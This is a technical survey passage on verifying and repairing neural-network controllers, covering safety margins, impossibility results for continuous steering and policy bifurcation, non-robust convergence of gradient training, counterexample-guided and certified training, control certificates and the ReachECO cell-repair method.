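Room for error can be made precise. For a controller that chooses among actions, let m(x) be the score of the best allowed action minus the score of the best forbidden one. The property holds at x when m(x) is positive, and m(x) = 0 is the decision boundary. If m changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs, then

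m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K·|x′ − x|

so a positive margin at x guarantees the property at every input closer than m(x)/K. With a margin of 2 and K = 10, that distance is 0.2. A property is therefore likely to hold in full if its input set is small and lies around situations that the controller handles with a wide margin. It is likely to fail if the set reaches up to a point where the correct action changes.

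The braking controller shows the same effect. After ordinary training with d = 0.02, it fails only between 0.09 and 0.1, so it meets the requirement to stand still at every point of [0, 0.09]. Ordinary training is enough for a designer who can accept this narrower property.

A controller can violate a property even when the property covers only a narrow set of inputs. The Aurora property about raising the rate fixes ten of the 30 inputs at exactly 1 and confines the other 20 to tiny ranges, so its input set has zero volume, but Eliyahu and colleagues still found a violation. Shrinking a small region doesn't help if the controller's decision is wrong in the middle of it.

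The evidence is stronger for the role of the reward. The surgical comparison changed one term of the reward and kept the task and the algorithm the same, and the number of properties without violations rose from four to nine. It reports only one set of violation rates per policy, so we can't tell how much they would change with another seed. The Atari and Pensieve results support the same conclusion less strongly, because nobody varied the reward in those studies.

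For training to secure a property, the reward has to depend heavily on it, not just agree with it. The boat's reward penalises crashes, but most of its violation rates are still above zero. Most of the Atari properties that all agents satisfied were ones an agent needs throughout the game to score at all, so violating them would have lowered the average reward far more than a rare crash or an overheated gun does.

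The case for a wide margin rests mainly on the calculation. Only one property in one task, the boat's third, is consistent with it, and none of these studies compared the margins of properties that held with those of properties that failed. Researchers could make this comparison with existing verifiers by computing the smallest value of m over each input set for controllers trained with many different seeds.

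## Two theoretical results: when no safe controller exists, and when training misses one

A counterexample shows that one trained network violates a property, but not whether another network could satisfy it or whether training would find that network. Two theoretical results answer these questions in simplified settings. In a steering problem, no continuous controller can meet the requirement, so better training cannot help. In a classification problem, networks that meet the requirement exist, but training converges to networks that don't.

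### A vehicle that must steer left or right

A vehicle drives towards an obstacle in the middle of the road and is too close to stop. Its controller receives the vehicle's lateral position y and outputs a steering command u(y), positive for left and negative for right. To miss the obstacle, the vehicle has to steer by at least a in one direction or the other. The property is therefore

|u(y)| ≥ a for every y in X

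where X is a stretch of positions across the road. Suppose that a vehicle at the far left of X can only pass on the left, and a vehicle at the far right can only pass on the right. Then u is at least a at one end of X and at most −a at the other. A continuous u takes every value between a and −a somewhere along the way, including 0, so from some positions the vehicle steers too little and hits the obstacle.

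If u changes by at most L per unit of y, the fall from a to −a takes up a distance of at least

2a / L

With a = 0.5 and L = 50, the property fails on an interval at least 0.02 wide. Larger weights allow a steeper slope, and raising L to 5,000 reduces the minimum width to 0.0002, but no finite L reduces it to zero. ReLU networks are continuous, so every ReLU network that directly outputs the steering command violates this property. The braking controller also needed a ramp, but that ramp could lie entirely outside X. The steering property covers the whole ramp, so moving the ramp only changes which positions lead to a collision.

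The argument fails if the vehicle can pass on the left from every position in X, because the constant command u = a is then continuous and safe. It also fails if the vehicle can brake in time, because standing still is safe, although the vehicle then never gets past the obstacle.

### Discrete actions and memory

A controller that chooses among "left", "straight" and "right" can switch abruptly from one turn to the other, even though its scores change continuously. Suppose the scores are y for left, −y for right and a constant c for straight. The higher-scoring turn has score |y|, so the vehicle goes straight wherever |y| is less than c. It drives into the obstacle from an interval 0.1 wide when c = 0.05, but never does when c = −0.05.

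A controller with discrete actions can therefore satisfy the property, but it isn't guaranteed to. Where the two turns tie, "straight" has to score lower than both. The forward-collision property in the Turtlebot study is similar in that it allows either turn and forbids moving forward. Only 81 of the 780 models passed it. The continuity argument doesn't explain the violations by the Turtlebot and ACAS Xu controllers, because they choose among discrete actions.

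A controller can also crash even when each of its decisions is right. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) used DQN to train a controller to steer a simulated vehicle past an obstacle. The vehicle moves forward at speed 1, and the controller chooses a lateral speed of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured lateral position. The vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but it crashed when it started on the line.

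Near the centre, the noise can make a vehicle that is slightly to the left appear to be on the right. It then steers right, back across the line, where the next error can send it left again. Either turn would be safe if the vehicle kept to it, but the turns cancel out and the vehicle drives straight ahead. De Priester and colleagues point out that arbitrarily small noise can cause this.

Their remedy is to have the controller remember which side it has chosen. They train two controllers on overlapping parts of the road, one for passing on each side. The vehicle keeps using the same controller until it leaves that controller's part, so the overlap has to be wider than the noise. In their test, the overlap was at least 0.11, and the vehicle got past the obstacle from all five starting positions under the same noise that made the original controller crash. The two controllers are also easier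 to train because neither has to learn an abrupt switch.

This works because the stored choice has only two values and can jump between them. Memory alone is not enough. If a recurrent network updates its memory continuously and always starts with the same memory, its motion still depends continuously on the starting position, so the continuity argument applies to it too.

### Policy bifurcation

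The steering argument concerns one decision, at the last moment when steering can still prevent a collision. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved a version for whole runs. They call a policy bifurcated if its action changes abruptly at some states.

The impossibility theorem assumes that the policy and the vehicle's dynamics both have bounded slope. The vehicle must reach a goal region by a fixed time T without touching the obstacle. If the permitted starting states include a closed loop around the obstacle, and every loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, then no continuous policy succeeds from every starting state.

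We can see why by placing a vehicle at every point of the starting loop and joining neighbours with a rubber band. Under a continuous policy, vehicles that start close together remain connected as they move, so the band may stretch but never tears. At time T, all the vehicles are in the goal region, where the band can shrink to a point. If no vehicle had hit the obstacle, a loop around the obstacle could shrink to a point without crossing it, which is impossible, so at least one vehicle must have collided.

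The requirement to reach the goal is essential. Without it, all the vehicles could stand still if their dynamics allowed it, and the band would stay where it was.

If the starting points don't surround the obstacle, a safe continuous policy may exist, but Zou and colleagues show that it has to pass the obstacle on the same side from every starting point. This means a detour from some of them, so the policy gets less reward than one that always takes the shorter side.

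The unsafe policy can then have the higher average reward. Suppose the starts are spread evenly over 2 metres, and always passing on the left lowers the reward by an average of 0.1 for vehicles that start on the right half, or 0.05 across all runs. A continuous policy that takes the shorter side, but collides from a band 1 centimetre wide, collides in 0.5% of runs. If each collision subtracts C from the reward, this policy scores higher whenever C is below 10. If the band is 1 millimetre wide, that threshold rises to 100. The penalty needed to make the safe policy score higher therefore grows as the network gets closer to an abrupt switch.

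Zou and colleagues' own method, MUPO, allows the switch. For each state, the network outputs two candidate actions, each with a spread and a probability, and the vehicle takes the more probable one. The candidates change gradually, but the action jumps where their probabilities cross. The method limits the network's slope to keep the network from approximating the jump with a steep ramp. The training loss includes an extra term that spreads the policy over several good actions, because the usual term tends to make the policy settle on one. The extra term's weight falls from 1 to 0 during training.

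The experiments compared MUPO with SAC and DSAC, two methods that train continuous policies, on two simulated driving tasks. In one, the vehicle has to get round a stationary obstacle. In the other, it has to pass ahead of or behind a vehicle approaching from the side. MUPO and DSAC earned similar average returns, higher than SAC's, and both seemed to meet the safety constraint in tests from random starts.

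The difference appeared near the centre line. Zou and colleagues started the vehicle at lateral positions of +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres. MUPO steered clearly to one side, while the continuous policies blended steering left with steering right and drove straight on. The failing starts formed a band less than a centimetre wide, which explains why the random tests missed them. If starts are spread over 2 metres, 100 random runs have about a 61% chance of missing a 1-centimetre band (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

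Zou and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real warehouse robot moving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to the side but hit it when it started in the centre. With MUPO, it avoided the obstacle from every start they tried. They report no collision rates, so the experiment doesn't measure how common the failure is.

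These experiments are weaker evidence for impossibility than the theorem is. In the task with the stationary obstacle, the starting positions all lie on the road in front of the obstacle rather than surrounding it. A continuous policy that always passed on the left might have been safe, so the collisions may result more from what training favours than from a limit on continuous policies. MUPO also has no memory of which side it has chosen, so noise near its switching line could in principle make it steer back and forth, as in de Priester and colleagues' example.

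Zou and colleagues say they were the first to identify the mechanism behind policy bifurcation. Control theorists already knew a closely related result. As *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) summarises it, in a bounded region with obstacles, no smooth control law can bring a system to a target from every starting point and keep it stable there. A robot that gets stuck in front of an obstacle fails this requirement even though it never collides. Known workarounds are discontinuous control laws, hybrid controllers that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and deliberate noise that pushes the system away from points where it would get stuck. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) says the impossibility result prompted much of the research on hybrid controllers, but notes that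 their robustness is much harder to guarantee.

### Robust networks that training does not find

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied a problem in which good networks exist and training still misses them. Their networks are classifiers with one hidden layer:

N(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The m training examples xᵢ have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. Each example is a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ of different examples are small compared with d.

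The property is that no small change to a training example flips its predicted class. Any two examples are at most 2√d apart, so a network can at best resist changes of a size proportional to √d. Vardi and colleagues call a network robust if it resists changes of that size.

The paper first proves that robust networks exist. If the inner product of any two different examples is at most c·d in absolute value, for some c below 1, then a network with one hidden unit per example can classify all of them correctly. Flipping any of these predictions requires changing the input by more than (1 − c)√d/4.

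Their main theorem is about gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It makes the following assumptions:

- Training minimises the exponential loss, Σ exp(−yᵢN(xᵢ)), or the similar logistic loss.
- Training gets far enough to classify every example correctly.
- Each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples.
- The number of examples m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the size of the largest product of two different examples.

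Under these conditions, training converges to a network for which one small change to the input flips the sign of the output on every example. The change is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones, and its length is at most proportional to √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d, which requires the products to stay bounded, this length stays bounded while √d keeps growing. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights from which training succeeds.

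### Why training prefers the fragile network

Vardi and colleagues explain the effect with a simple dataset. Each of d examples has a single nonzero entry, √d, in a different position. Half the examples are positive and half negative. Two networks classify them all correctly, each with one hidden unit per example and output weights vⱼ = yⱼ:

| | Input weights | Bias | Output on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
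| Robust network | 2xⱼ/d | −1 | exactly its label |
| Fragile network | xⱼ/d | 0 | exactly its label |

If d = 10,000, each example has length 100. In the robust network, every example activates only its own unit, and the other units receive −1. A change to the input must have length at least 50 to bring the output to zero or activate another unit.

In the fragile network, the other units receive exactly 0, so any increase activates them. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to negative examples makes each negative unit output 0.0004. Together these units contribute −2, which changes the output for a positive example from 1 to −1. The change to the input has a length of only 2.8. The same change leaves the robust network's output at 1, because its negative units still receive about −0.999.

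Training favours the fragile network because it needs smaller weights. The exponential loss never reaches zero, so once all the examples are correct, training keeps lowering the loss by enlarging the weights. Earlier work had shown that their direction then approaches that of a solution to the conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights and biases while keeping yᵢN(xᵢ) at 1 or more for every example. These are first-order conditions, like a zero slope, so the solution may not be the true minimum.

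Multiplying a unit's output weight by some factor and dividing its input weights and bias by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so we compare the two networks using the scaling that makes this sum smallest for each. The sum is then about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one. The biases of −1 account for nearly all of the difference, since without them the robust network's sum would be only about 400. But these biases keep the robust network's other units safely inactive.

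The theorem's proof covers every solution of the first-order conditions and has three steps. First, Vardi and colleagues show that the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 on every training example. Second, each unit's input weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, subtracting a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ from a positive example never raises the input of a unit with a positive output weight. Third, the same change raises the input of every unit with a negative output weight. The first part of this change brings these inputs up to at least 0, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

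The limit on m is restrictive, so Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to d^1.5 random examples, with d between 100 and 1,000. The change that the theorem predicts was still much shorter than √d, and it flipped the classification of every example whose margin was close to the smallest. Those examples made up at least 92% of each dataset. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

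### Conditions under which the bias disappears

Later work extended the result to clustered data and found ways to avoid the problem. A 2023 result by Frei and colleagues shows that on such data a two-layer ReLU network can classify new examples well and still be easy to fool, even though a much more robust network exists. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) starts from this result.

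*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this happens during training. The data consists of k clusters with orthogonal centres of length √d, and each class contains several clusters. A robust network would use separate hidden units for separate clusters. Gradient descent instead makes each unit's weights approach an average of the cluster centres. Input changes proportional in size to √(d/k) can then fool the trained network, whereas a robust network could withstand changes proportional to √d. With 100 clusters, the two sizes differ by a factor of ten, apart from constants.

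More detailed labels remove the problem in this setting. If the network is trained to predict each example's cluster, instead of only its class, it learns separate features. The classifier built from it resists input changes of size proportional to √d. Neither the data nor the basic architecture has to change.

Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that changing the activation function can also help. In their setting, the cluster centres have length 1 and are √2 apart, so no classifier can reliably resist input changes of size √2/2, or about 0.71. Some classifiers come arbitrarily close to this limit when the dimension is high enough, but ReLU networks trained by gradient descent resist only changes of order 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters.

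Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a version that raises its output to a power p and rescales it. For inputs of length about 1, this multiplies the ReLU's output by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. If a unit's weights point towards the average of 16 cluster centres, the cosine of the angle to each centre is 1/4, so with p = 3 the unit's response shrinks by a factor of 16. A unit that points at a single centre keeps its full response to that cluster. Averaging therefore becomes a poor strategy, and gradient flow aligns each unit with one cluster.

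They prove that this leads to a nearly optimal classifier for every p above 2, but under strict conditions. The clusters must be tight, the starting weights must be small, and every cluster must have at least one unit that starts clearly closest to it. Ordinary random starting weights don't meet the last condition, although training from them also succeeded in experiments. In a test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, p = 3 gave a nearly optimal classifier. A ReLU network, a four-layer network and a network with the smooth activation tanh all failed, so neither depth nor a different activation function is enough by itself.

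Even when gradient descent converges to the robust solution, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to it from almost all starting weights that classify both points correctly, but the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

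Of 10,000 trials with random starting weights, 2,368 learned to classify both points. In about a tenth of these, the boundary approaches 0, its best position, roughly as c/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps and c is a constant of at least 1. Getting within 0.01 of the best position would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. When biases start at zero, as is common, these networks begin with their boundary exactly at 0, and training pushes it away before bringing it back very slowly.

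### What carries over to controllers

Vardi and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly explain the failures of the controllers in earlier sections, because its limit on m, the number of training examples, is far too strict. Even if the examples were perfectly orthogonal, the theorem would cover at most three for the Turtlebot networks, which have nine inputs, and two for an ACAS Xu network, which has five. An extension covers larger datasets if the examples with the smallest margin meet the conditions, but successive observations of a moving robot tend to be similar, so they are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal.

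The training objective also differs from the theorem's. The theorem relies on weights growing without bound, but the ACAS Xu networks learned scores by regression, and a squared error can reach its minimum at finite weights, so this growth need not occur. In reinforcement learning, there are no fixed labels, and the controller's own actions change the data. The controller closest to the theorem's setting would be a two-layer network with many inputs that imitates a choice between two actions.

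The theorem also covers only one kind of property, resistance to small changes around training examples. A requirement that a robot tolerate sensor noise has this form. Most properties in the earlier studies don't, because they cover large regions or many decisions in a row.

Training a controller for reward can miss a safe solution because there are fewer and fewer failures to learn from. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that estimate from experience which states are still safe. It proves that the upper bound on the estimation error rises as violations become rarer, which can make the policy less safe. A rising bound doesn't prove that the actual error rises in every run, so this result is weaker than a proof that training converges to unsafe controllers.

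### Telling the cases apart

When a trained controller violates a property, the right response depends on which of three cases applies:

| Case | Example | Do more seeds help? | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Continuous steering from starts all around an obstacle | No | Discrete switching, or a weaker requirement |
| Possible but not found | Two-layer ReLU classifiers on nearly orthogonal data | No | Different labels, activation function or objective |
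| Found only sometimes | PPO on the Turtlebot, where 24 of 260 models passed all three collision checks | Yes | Verifying many candidates and keeping one that passes |

A "violated" result for one network doesn't show which of these cases applies, because it is correct in all of them. But a single network that satisfies the property rules out impossibility. That network can come from a different training method, or a designer can construct it by hand, as Vardi and colleagues did. In the Turtlebot study, none of the 260 DDQN models passed the alternating-loop check, but 115 Reinforce models with the same layer sizes did, so networks of that size can satisfy the property.

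It is harder to tell whether DDQN never finds such a network or only rarely does. The 260 models came from 52 seeds. If each seed had a 5.6% chance of producing at least one passing model, all 52 would fail about 5% of the time (0.944⁵² ≈ 0.05). More seeds would lower this 5.6% upper limit but never bring it to zero, so only a proof about the training method itself could show that it always misses the safe networks.

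## Controllers trained or repaired to meet the property

Networks with the layer sizes of the ACAS Xu controllers can satisfy every property that applies to them. In *ART*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) retrained the 36 networks with known violations and proved that all 36 then met their properties. The original networks violated some of these properties because their training objective didn't include them.

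Designers can build a property into training or impose it on a finished network. Either way, they face a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise L(θ) subject to f(N(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the ordinary training loss. The function f is negative exactly when the output lies outside Y. For ACAS Xu property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the worst (highest) score, f is the highest score among the four turns minus the score for clear of conflict. The problem is difficult because X contains infinitely many inputs, each with its own constraint.

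### Finding counterexamples and retraining

Counterexample-guided training replaces the infinite set of constraints with a finite list that grows as the search finds new failures. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, do this as follows:

1. An optimiser searches X for the input with the lowest value of f. If that value is negative, the input is a counterexample and joins the list.
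2. Training continues on the original data, with a penalty μᵢ · max(0, −f(N(xᵢ))) for each counterexample xᵢ. Every μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever the retrained network still fails on that input.
3. The optimiser searches again. Once it finds nothing, a verifier tries to prove the property.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the optimiser missed, the tool returns to step 2.

Because the penalty applies to individual inputs and has a kink at zero, a finite weight can remove a violation completely, which an averaged penalty on the braking controller could not do.

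Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried the tool on 36 repair tasks with ACAS Xu networks. It repaired and certified 28, the verifier left 2 undecided, and 6 timed out after three hours. They also tested DL2, a method that adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't check the result. When they ran a verifier on the networks trained with DL2, only 3 of the 36 passed.

All 28 successes were on property 2, whose violations the developers considered acceptable. The tool ran out of time on property 8, the only one of the ten properties whose violation was a clear error, and on a combination of five properties for the same network. None of the three rival methods repaired the violation of property 8 either.

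The median repaired network gave different advice from the original on 0.5% of inputs sampled evenly from the domain. Property 2 covers only about 0.02% of the domain, so most of the changes must lie outside the region the repair was meant to fix. The final proof covered only property 2, so it doesn't show whether those changes are safe.

Fixing more failures at once can also reduce accuracy more. In a test on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy, making it robust around one image lowered median accuracy to 96.0%, and making it robust around ten images at once lowered it to 93.1%.

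### Whether the loop ends

The loop may never finish, depending on which counterexamples the verifier returns. After ordinary training with d = 0.02, the braking controller fails between 0.09 and 0.1. If the verifier always returns the midpoint of the failing interval, the first counterexample is 0.095. Retraining moves the start of the ramp only to 0.095, because moving it further would raise the loss. The next counterexample is 0.0975, then 0.09875, and so on. Each round halves the failing interval without eliminating it. If the verifier instead returns x = 0.1, where the speed is highest, one round is enough.

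Boetius and colleagues proved that this can happen even with very simple models. In their example, the counterexamples approach the middle of X, and more than half of X still fails after any number of rounds. Their other results assume that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample:

| Model and input set | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | yes |
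| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, box | yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | no |

For the linear models and single neurons, a worst counterexample can always be found at a corner of X. X has finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new ones. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere in X and can move after each round of retraining. This case, which includes the ACAS Xu properties, is unresolved.

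Repairing with arbitrary counterexamples caused no visible problems in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired most ACAS Xu networks faster with a verifier that stops at the first counterexample than with one that searches for the worst. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding them usually took more time than this saved.

### Training on bounds

Lin and colleagues train with bounds on the network's output instead of individual counterexamples. Their method divides X into regions, computes bounds over each region, and includes the worst output they allow in the training loss. A loss of zero proves that the property holds throughout X, because the bounds cover every input.

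The paper illustrates this with a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore a nearby object. It must report anything in front of the car that is stationary or approaching. Over the whole input set, interval bounds put the score for "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and the score for "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625, so "ignore" could lead by as much as 11.875. Splitting the input set in half along both dimensions reduces the largest possible lead to 9.125, so at least 2.75 of the 11.875 came from loose bounds.

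Training on the original figure would partly penalize the network for errors it doesn't make. The method therefore alternates between adjusting the weights and splitting the regions with the largest loss. In this example, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with X divided into 76 regions.

For the ACAS Xu networks, Lin and colleagues used tighter bounds and trained on the original networks' advice for 10,000 sampled inputs. The 36 retrained networks agreed with the originals on an average of 96.1% of test inputs. Without splitting, the method certified only 94% of the networks, and agreement fell to 94.5%.

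The lost agreement seems to come mostly from the retraining itself. Lin and colleagues also applied the method to the nine networks that already satisfied their properties. Leaving these networks unchanged would have preserved full agreement, but after retraining it averaged only 96.25%, almost the same as for the unsafe networks.

They also retrained eight networks on counterexamples, but in most cases this did not make them satisfy the properties. SpecRepair had 28 successes in a different test, all of them on property 2, whereas the eight networks together cover all ten properties. SpecRepair also increases the penalty on counterexamples that persist.

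Training on bounds doesn't always reach zero loss. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, Lin and colleagues certified 481 of 500 properties, compared with 328 for an existing network. Training then stopped making progress, and accuracy was 96.8% instead of 99.9%.

Li and colleagues call this approach certified training. Gradient descent can improve the verifier's bounds directly because they change smoothly enough with the network's weights. On the braking controller, the upper bound on speed over [0, 0.1] would be s, so the loss would act like the k·s penalty, which made s = 0 optimal at a finite penalty weight. Certified training also favours networks with tight bounds, which are easier to verify. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, it produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

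### Certificates for the whole motion

The methods above ensure single-step properties. For closed-loop properties, Li and colleagues explain how to verify two common kinds of certificate. These certificates are functions that define a set of states the system never leaves, and a designer can train them alongside the controller.

A Lyapunov function V acts like an energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If g(x) = f(x, N(x)) is the next state, where f is now the model of the environment, the verifier checks that every x in a box B meets one of two conditions:

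- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

The first condition exempts states with too much energy. From any other state in B, the system stays in B and loses at least a share κ of its energy at each step, so its energy can never rise to ρ. With κ = 0.1, less than 1% of the energy remains after 44 steps.

The guarantee covers only the states in B with V(x) below ρ. Suppose the controlled system follows g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³, and take V(x) = x², κ = 0.1 and B = [−2, 2]. The energy falls fast enough as long as x² is at most about 0.897, so ρ = 0.89 works and certifies all starts between −0.943 and 0.943. A start at 0.97 also leads to the target, but the certificate doesn't cover it. A start at 1.1 leads to 1.22 and then keeps moving away. So this certificate can get a "holds" result even though the controller fails from nearly half of B.

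A barrier function h serves safety rather than convergence. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the verifier checks that, everywhere in the safe set,

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

For a robot that must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall, h can be the distance minus 0.2. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.7 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 0.3 metres away. The permitted speed shrinks to zero at 0.2 metres, so the robot never gets closer than that.

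### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning sounds similar but promises much less. It usually solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ l

where cₜ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and l is a limit set by the designer. If a run ends at the first collision and γ = 1, a limit of 0.01 permits a collision in one run out of 100. In the navigation tests by He and colleagues, none of the constrained methods kept the robot safe in every state it visited.

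Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, describe the usual training method. It subtracts λ times the excess cost from the objective, raises λ while the cost is above the limit l, and lowers it towards zero while the cost is below. When l = 0, the cost can never be below the limit, so λ never falls. Marzari and colleagues warn that very low limits can produce controllers that no longer solve the task.

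The ε-retrain method starts some training runs near states that led to violations. After each violation, it builds a small box around the state just before it, for example 0.05 wide in every sensor reading. It merges similar boxes to keep the list short. Each new run starts from one of these boxes with probability ε, which falls during training, and otherwise from an ordinary starting state. In tests on simulated walking, power grids and robot navigation, this made training more efficient and the controllers more compliant.

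The effect is similar to weighting unsafe errors more heavily. If restarts made the braking controller's dangerous distances 100 times as common as the others, the best s would fall from 0.5 to 0.091, the same as with w = 100. The method learns only from violations that occur in training, so it can't add a box for a region the controller has never entered.

### Repairing individual cells

Retraining changes weights that affect the controller's output across the whole input domain. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) introduces ReachECO, which avoids this by changing the controller only in selected cells of the state space.

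Some controllers use small Boolean lookup tables instead of weighted sums. They can be trained with gradient descent, but once trained they divide the state space into a grid and take one fixed action in each cell. Verification can therefore use the exact action in each cell and needs bounds only for the motion that follows.

A closed-loop repair often has to change a decision well before the failure. In one of their tasks, a car approaches a slower one and can reduce the closing speed by up to 100 metres per second every second. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second, it needs 50²/(2 × 100) = 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. At 12 metres the cars haven't touched, but every available action leads to a crash. ReachECO handles this by searching backwards:

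1. It encloses the states that the car can reach, step by step, including its motion between decisions.
2. If an enclosure touches an unsafe state, ReachECO returns to the boxes of states that led there and tries other actions.
3. If no action keeps a box safe, it goes back another step and looks for a plan that is one step longer. An action can lead to several boxes, and the plan must include a safe action for each.
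4. A constraint solver combines the plans, because each cell can have only one action. It prefers actions close to the original ones. If the plans conflict, the search goes further back.
5. ReachECO changes the selected cells and resumes the forward check from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The process succeeds when the forward check reaches its step limit without a failure, or when a further step adds no new states, in which case the proof covers unlimited time. If the search returns to the starting states without finding a solution, the result is undecided.

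Kresse and colleagues proved that ReachECO always ends, assuming the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. The grid and the list of actions are finite, so only finitely many controllers are possible, and each repair rules out at least the current one. Retraining a neural network has no such guarantee, because its weights can take infinitely many values.

The method certified every controller in three simulated tasks:

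| Task | State variables | Controllers certified | Unsafe sampled runs before repair | Extent of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 of 5 | 12.2% to 33.4% | 8.2% of states on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0%, 0% and 24.1% | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Car among obstacles | 4 | 1 of 1 | 0% | 39 cells |

The docking result stands out because no entrant in a 2025 verification competition could certify the full set of starting states for a similar task. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set and followed the spacecraft for more than 850 steps.

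### Reward after the repair

The repaired cruise controllers had no collisions in 1,000 sampled runs each, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Almost all of this gain came from avoiding collisions. Before the repair, an average of 24.6% of runs ended in a collision, which carried a penalty of 2,000 points. A run that crashed early also missed most of the roughly 3,860 points it could have earned. Together, these losses come to about 5,860 points per collision, or 1,440 points averaged over all runs, close to the actual increase of 1,427.

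Such a gain is possible only when a controller fails often. The two docking controllers that had no unsafe runs in the sample kept the same reward after the repair, while the third's reward rose from 3.00 to 3.06.

These cruise-control figures come from a version of ReachECO that was given the exact braking limit. When only collisions were specified as unsafe, it still certified all five controllers, but it took 19 seconds instead of 2 and changed the action in 12.6% of states.

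Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples, also with knowledge of the braking limit, produced a certified controller of the same kind but changed the output in 96.9% of states. Both methods remove every collision covered by the proof, but after retraining a designer would have to recheck almost everything else about the controller, such as comfort or fuel use.

Kresse and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without a proof. They trained a separate ReLU controller for another 200,000 steps with a reward based on the smallest distance to the car ahead. They repeated this five times and tested ten saved versions from each run. Every version still collided from some starting states near the braking limit, and in some runs the reward fell substantially. The starting network differed from the five that ReachECO repaired, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the result fits the earlier evidence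 that more training on a better reward doesn't by itself remove the last failures.

### A failure that 1,000 runs did not show

Before the repair, the car among obstacles showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. The controller passed verification only after ReachECO changed 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller could have crashed.

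The test runs can't rule out a real collision. If the true collision rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs would show no collision about 5% of the time. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the repaired regions, so they provide little evidence about the controller's behaviour there. The timing also makes a collision plausible, because the car starts 2 to 3 metres in front of an obstacle and moves at almost 1 metre per second.

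Loose bounds are just as plausible an explanation, because a box around several positions that narrowly miss a corner can overlap the obstacle. Kresse and colleagues describe their bounds as relatively coarse. ReachECO rechecks suspected failures by separating merged boxes and dividing the motion between decisions into 100 segments instead of 10. This removes some false alarms, but the method still bounds positions with boxes.

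A concrete run of the original controller that ends in a collision would show that the failure was real, as Bak and Tran's replayed encounters did for ACAS Xu. A proof with tighter bounds could instead show that the original controller was safe. ReachECO requires neither, because it changes the controller until the available bounds are good enough for a proof. If the original controller was already safe, the 39 changes made the car easier to verify without making it safer.

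### Limits of size and of the model

The certified closed-loop systems here have only two or four state variables. The docking controller's grid has 161 thresholds per variable, so it has 162⁴, or about 690 million, cells. A grid this fine over the nine inputs of the Turtlebot networks would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ cells. ReachECO examines only the cells the system can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still call higher dimensions the most important challenge.

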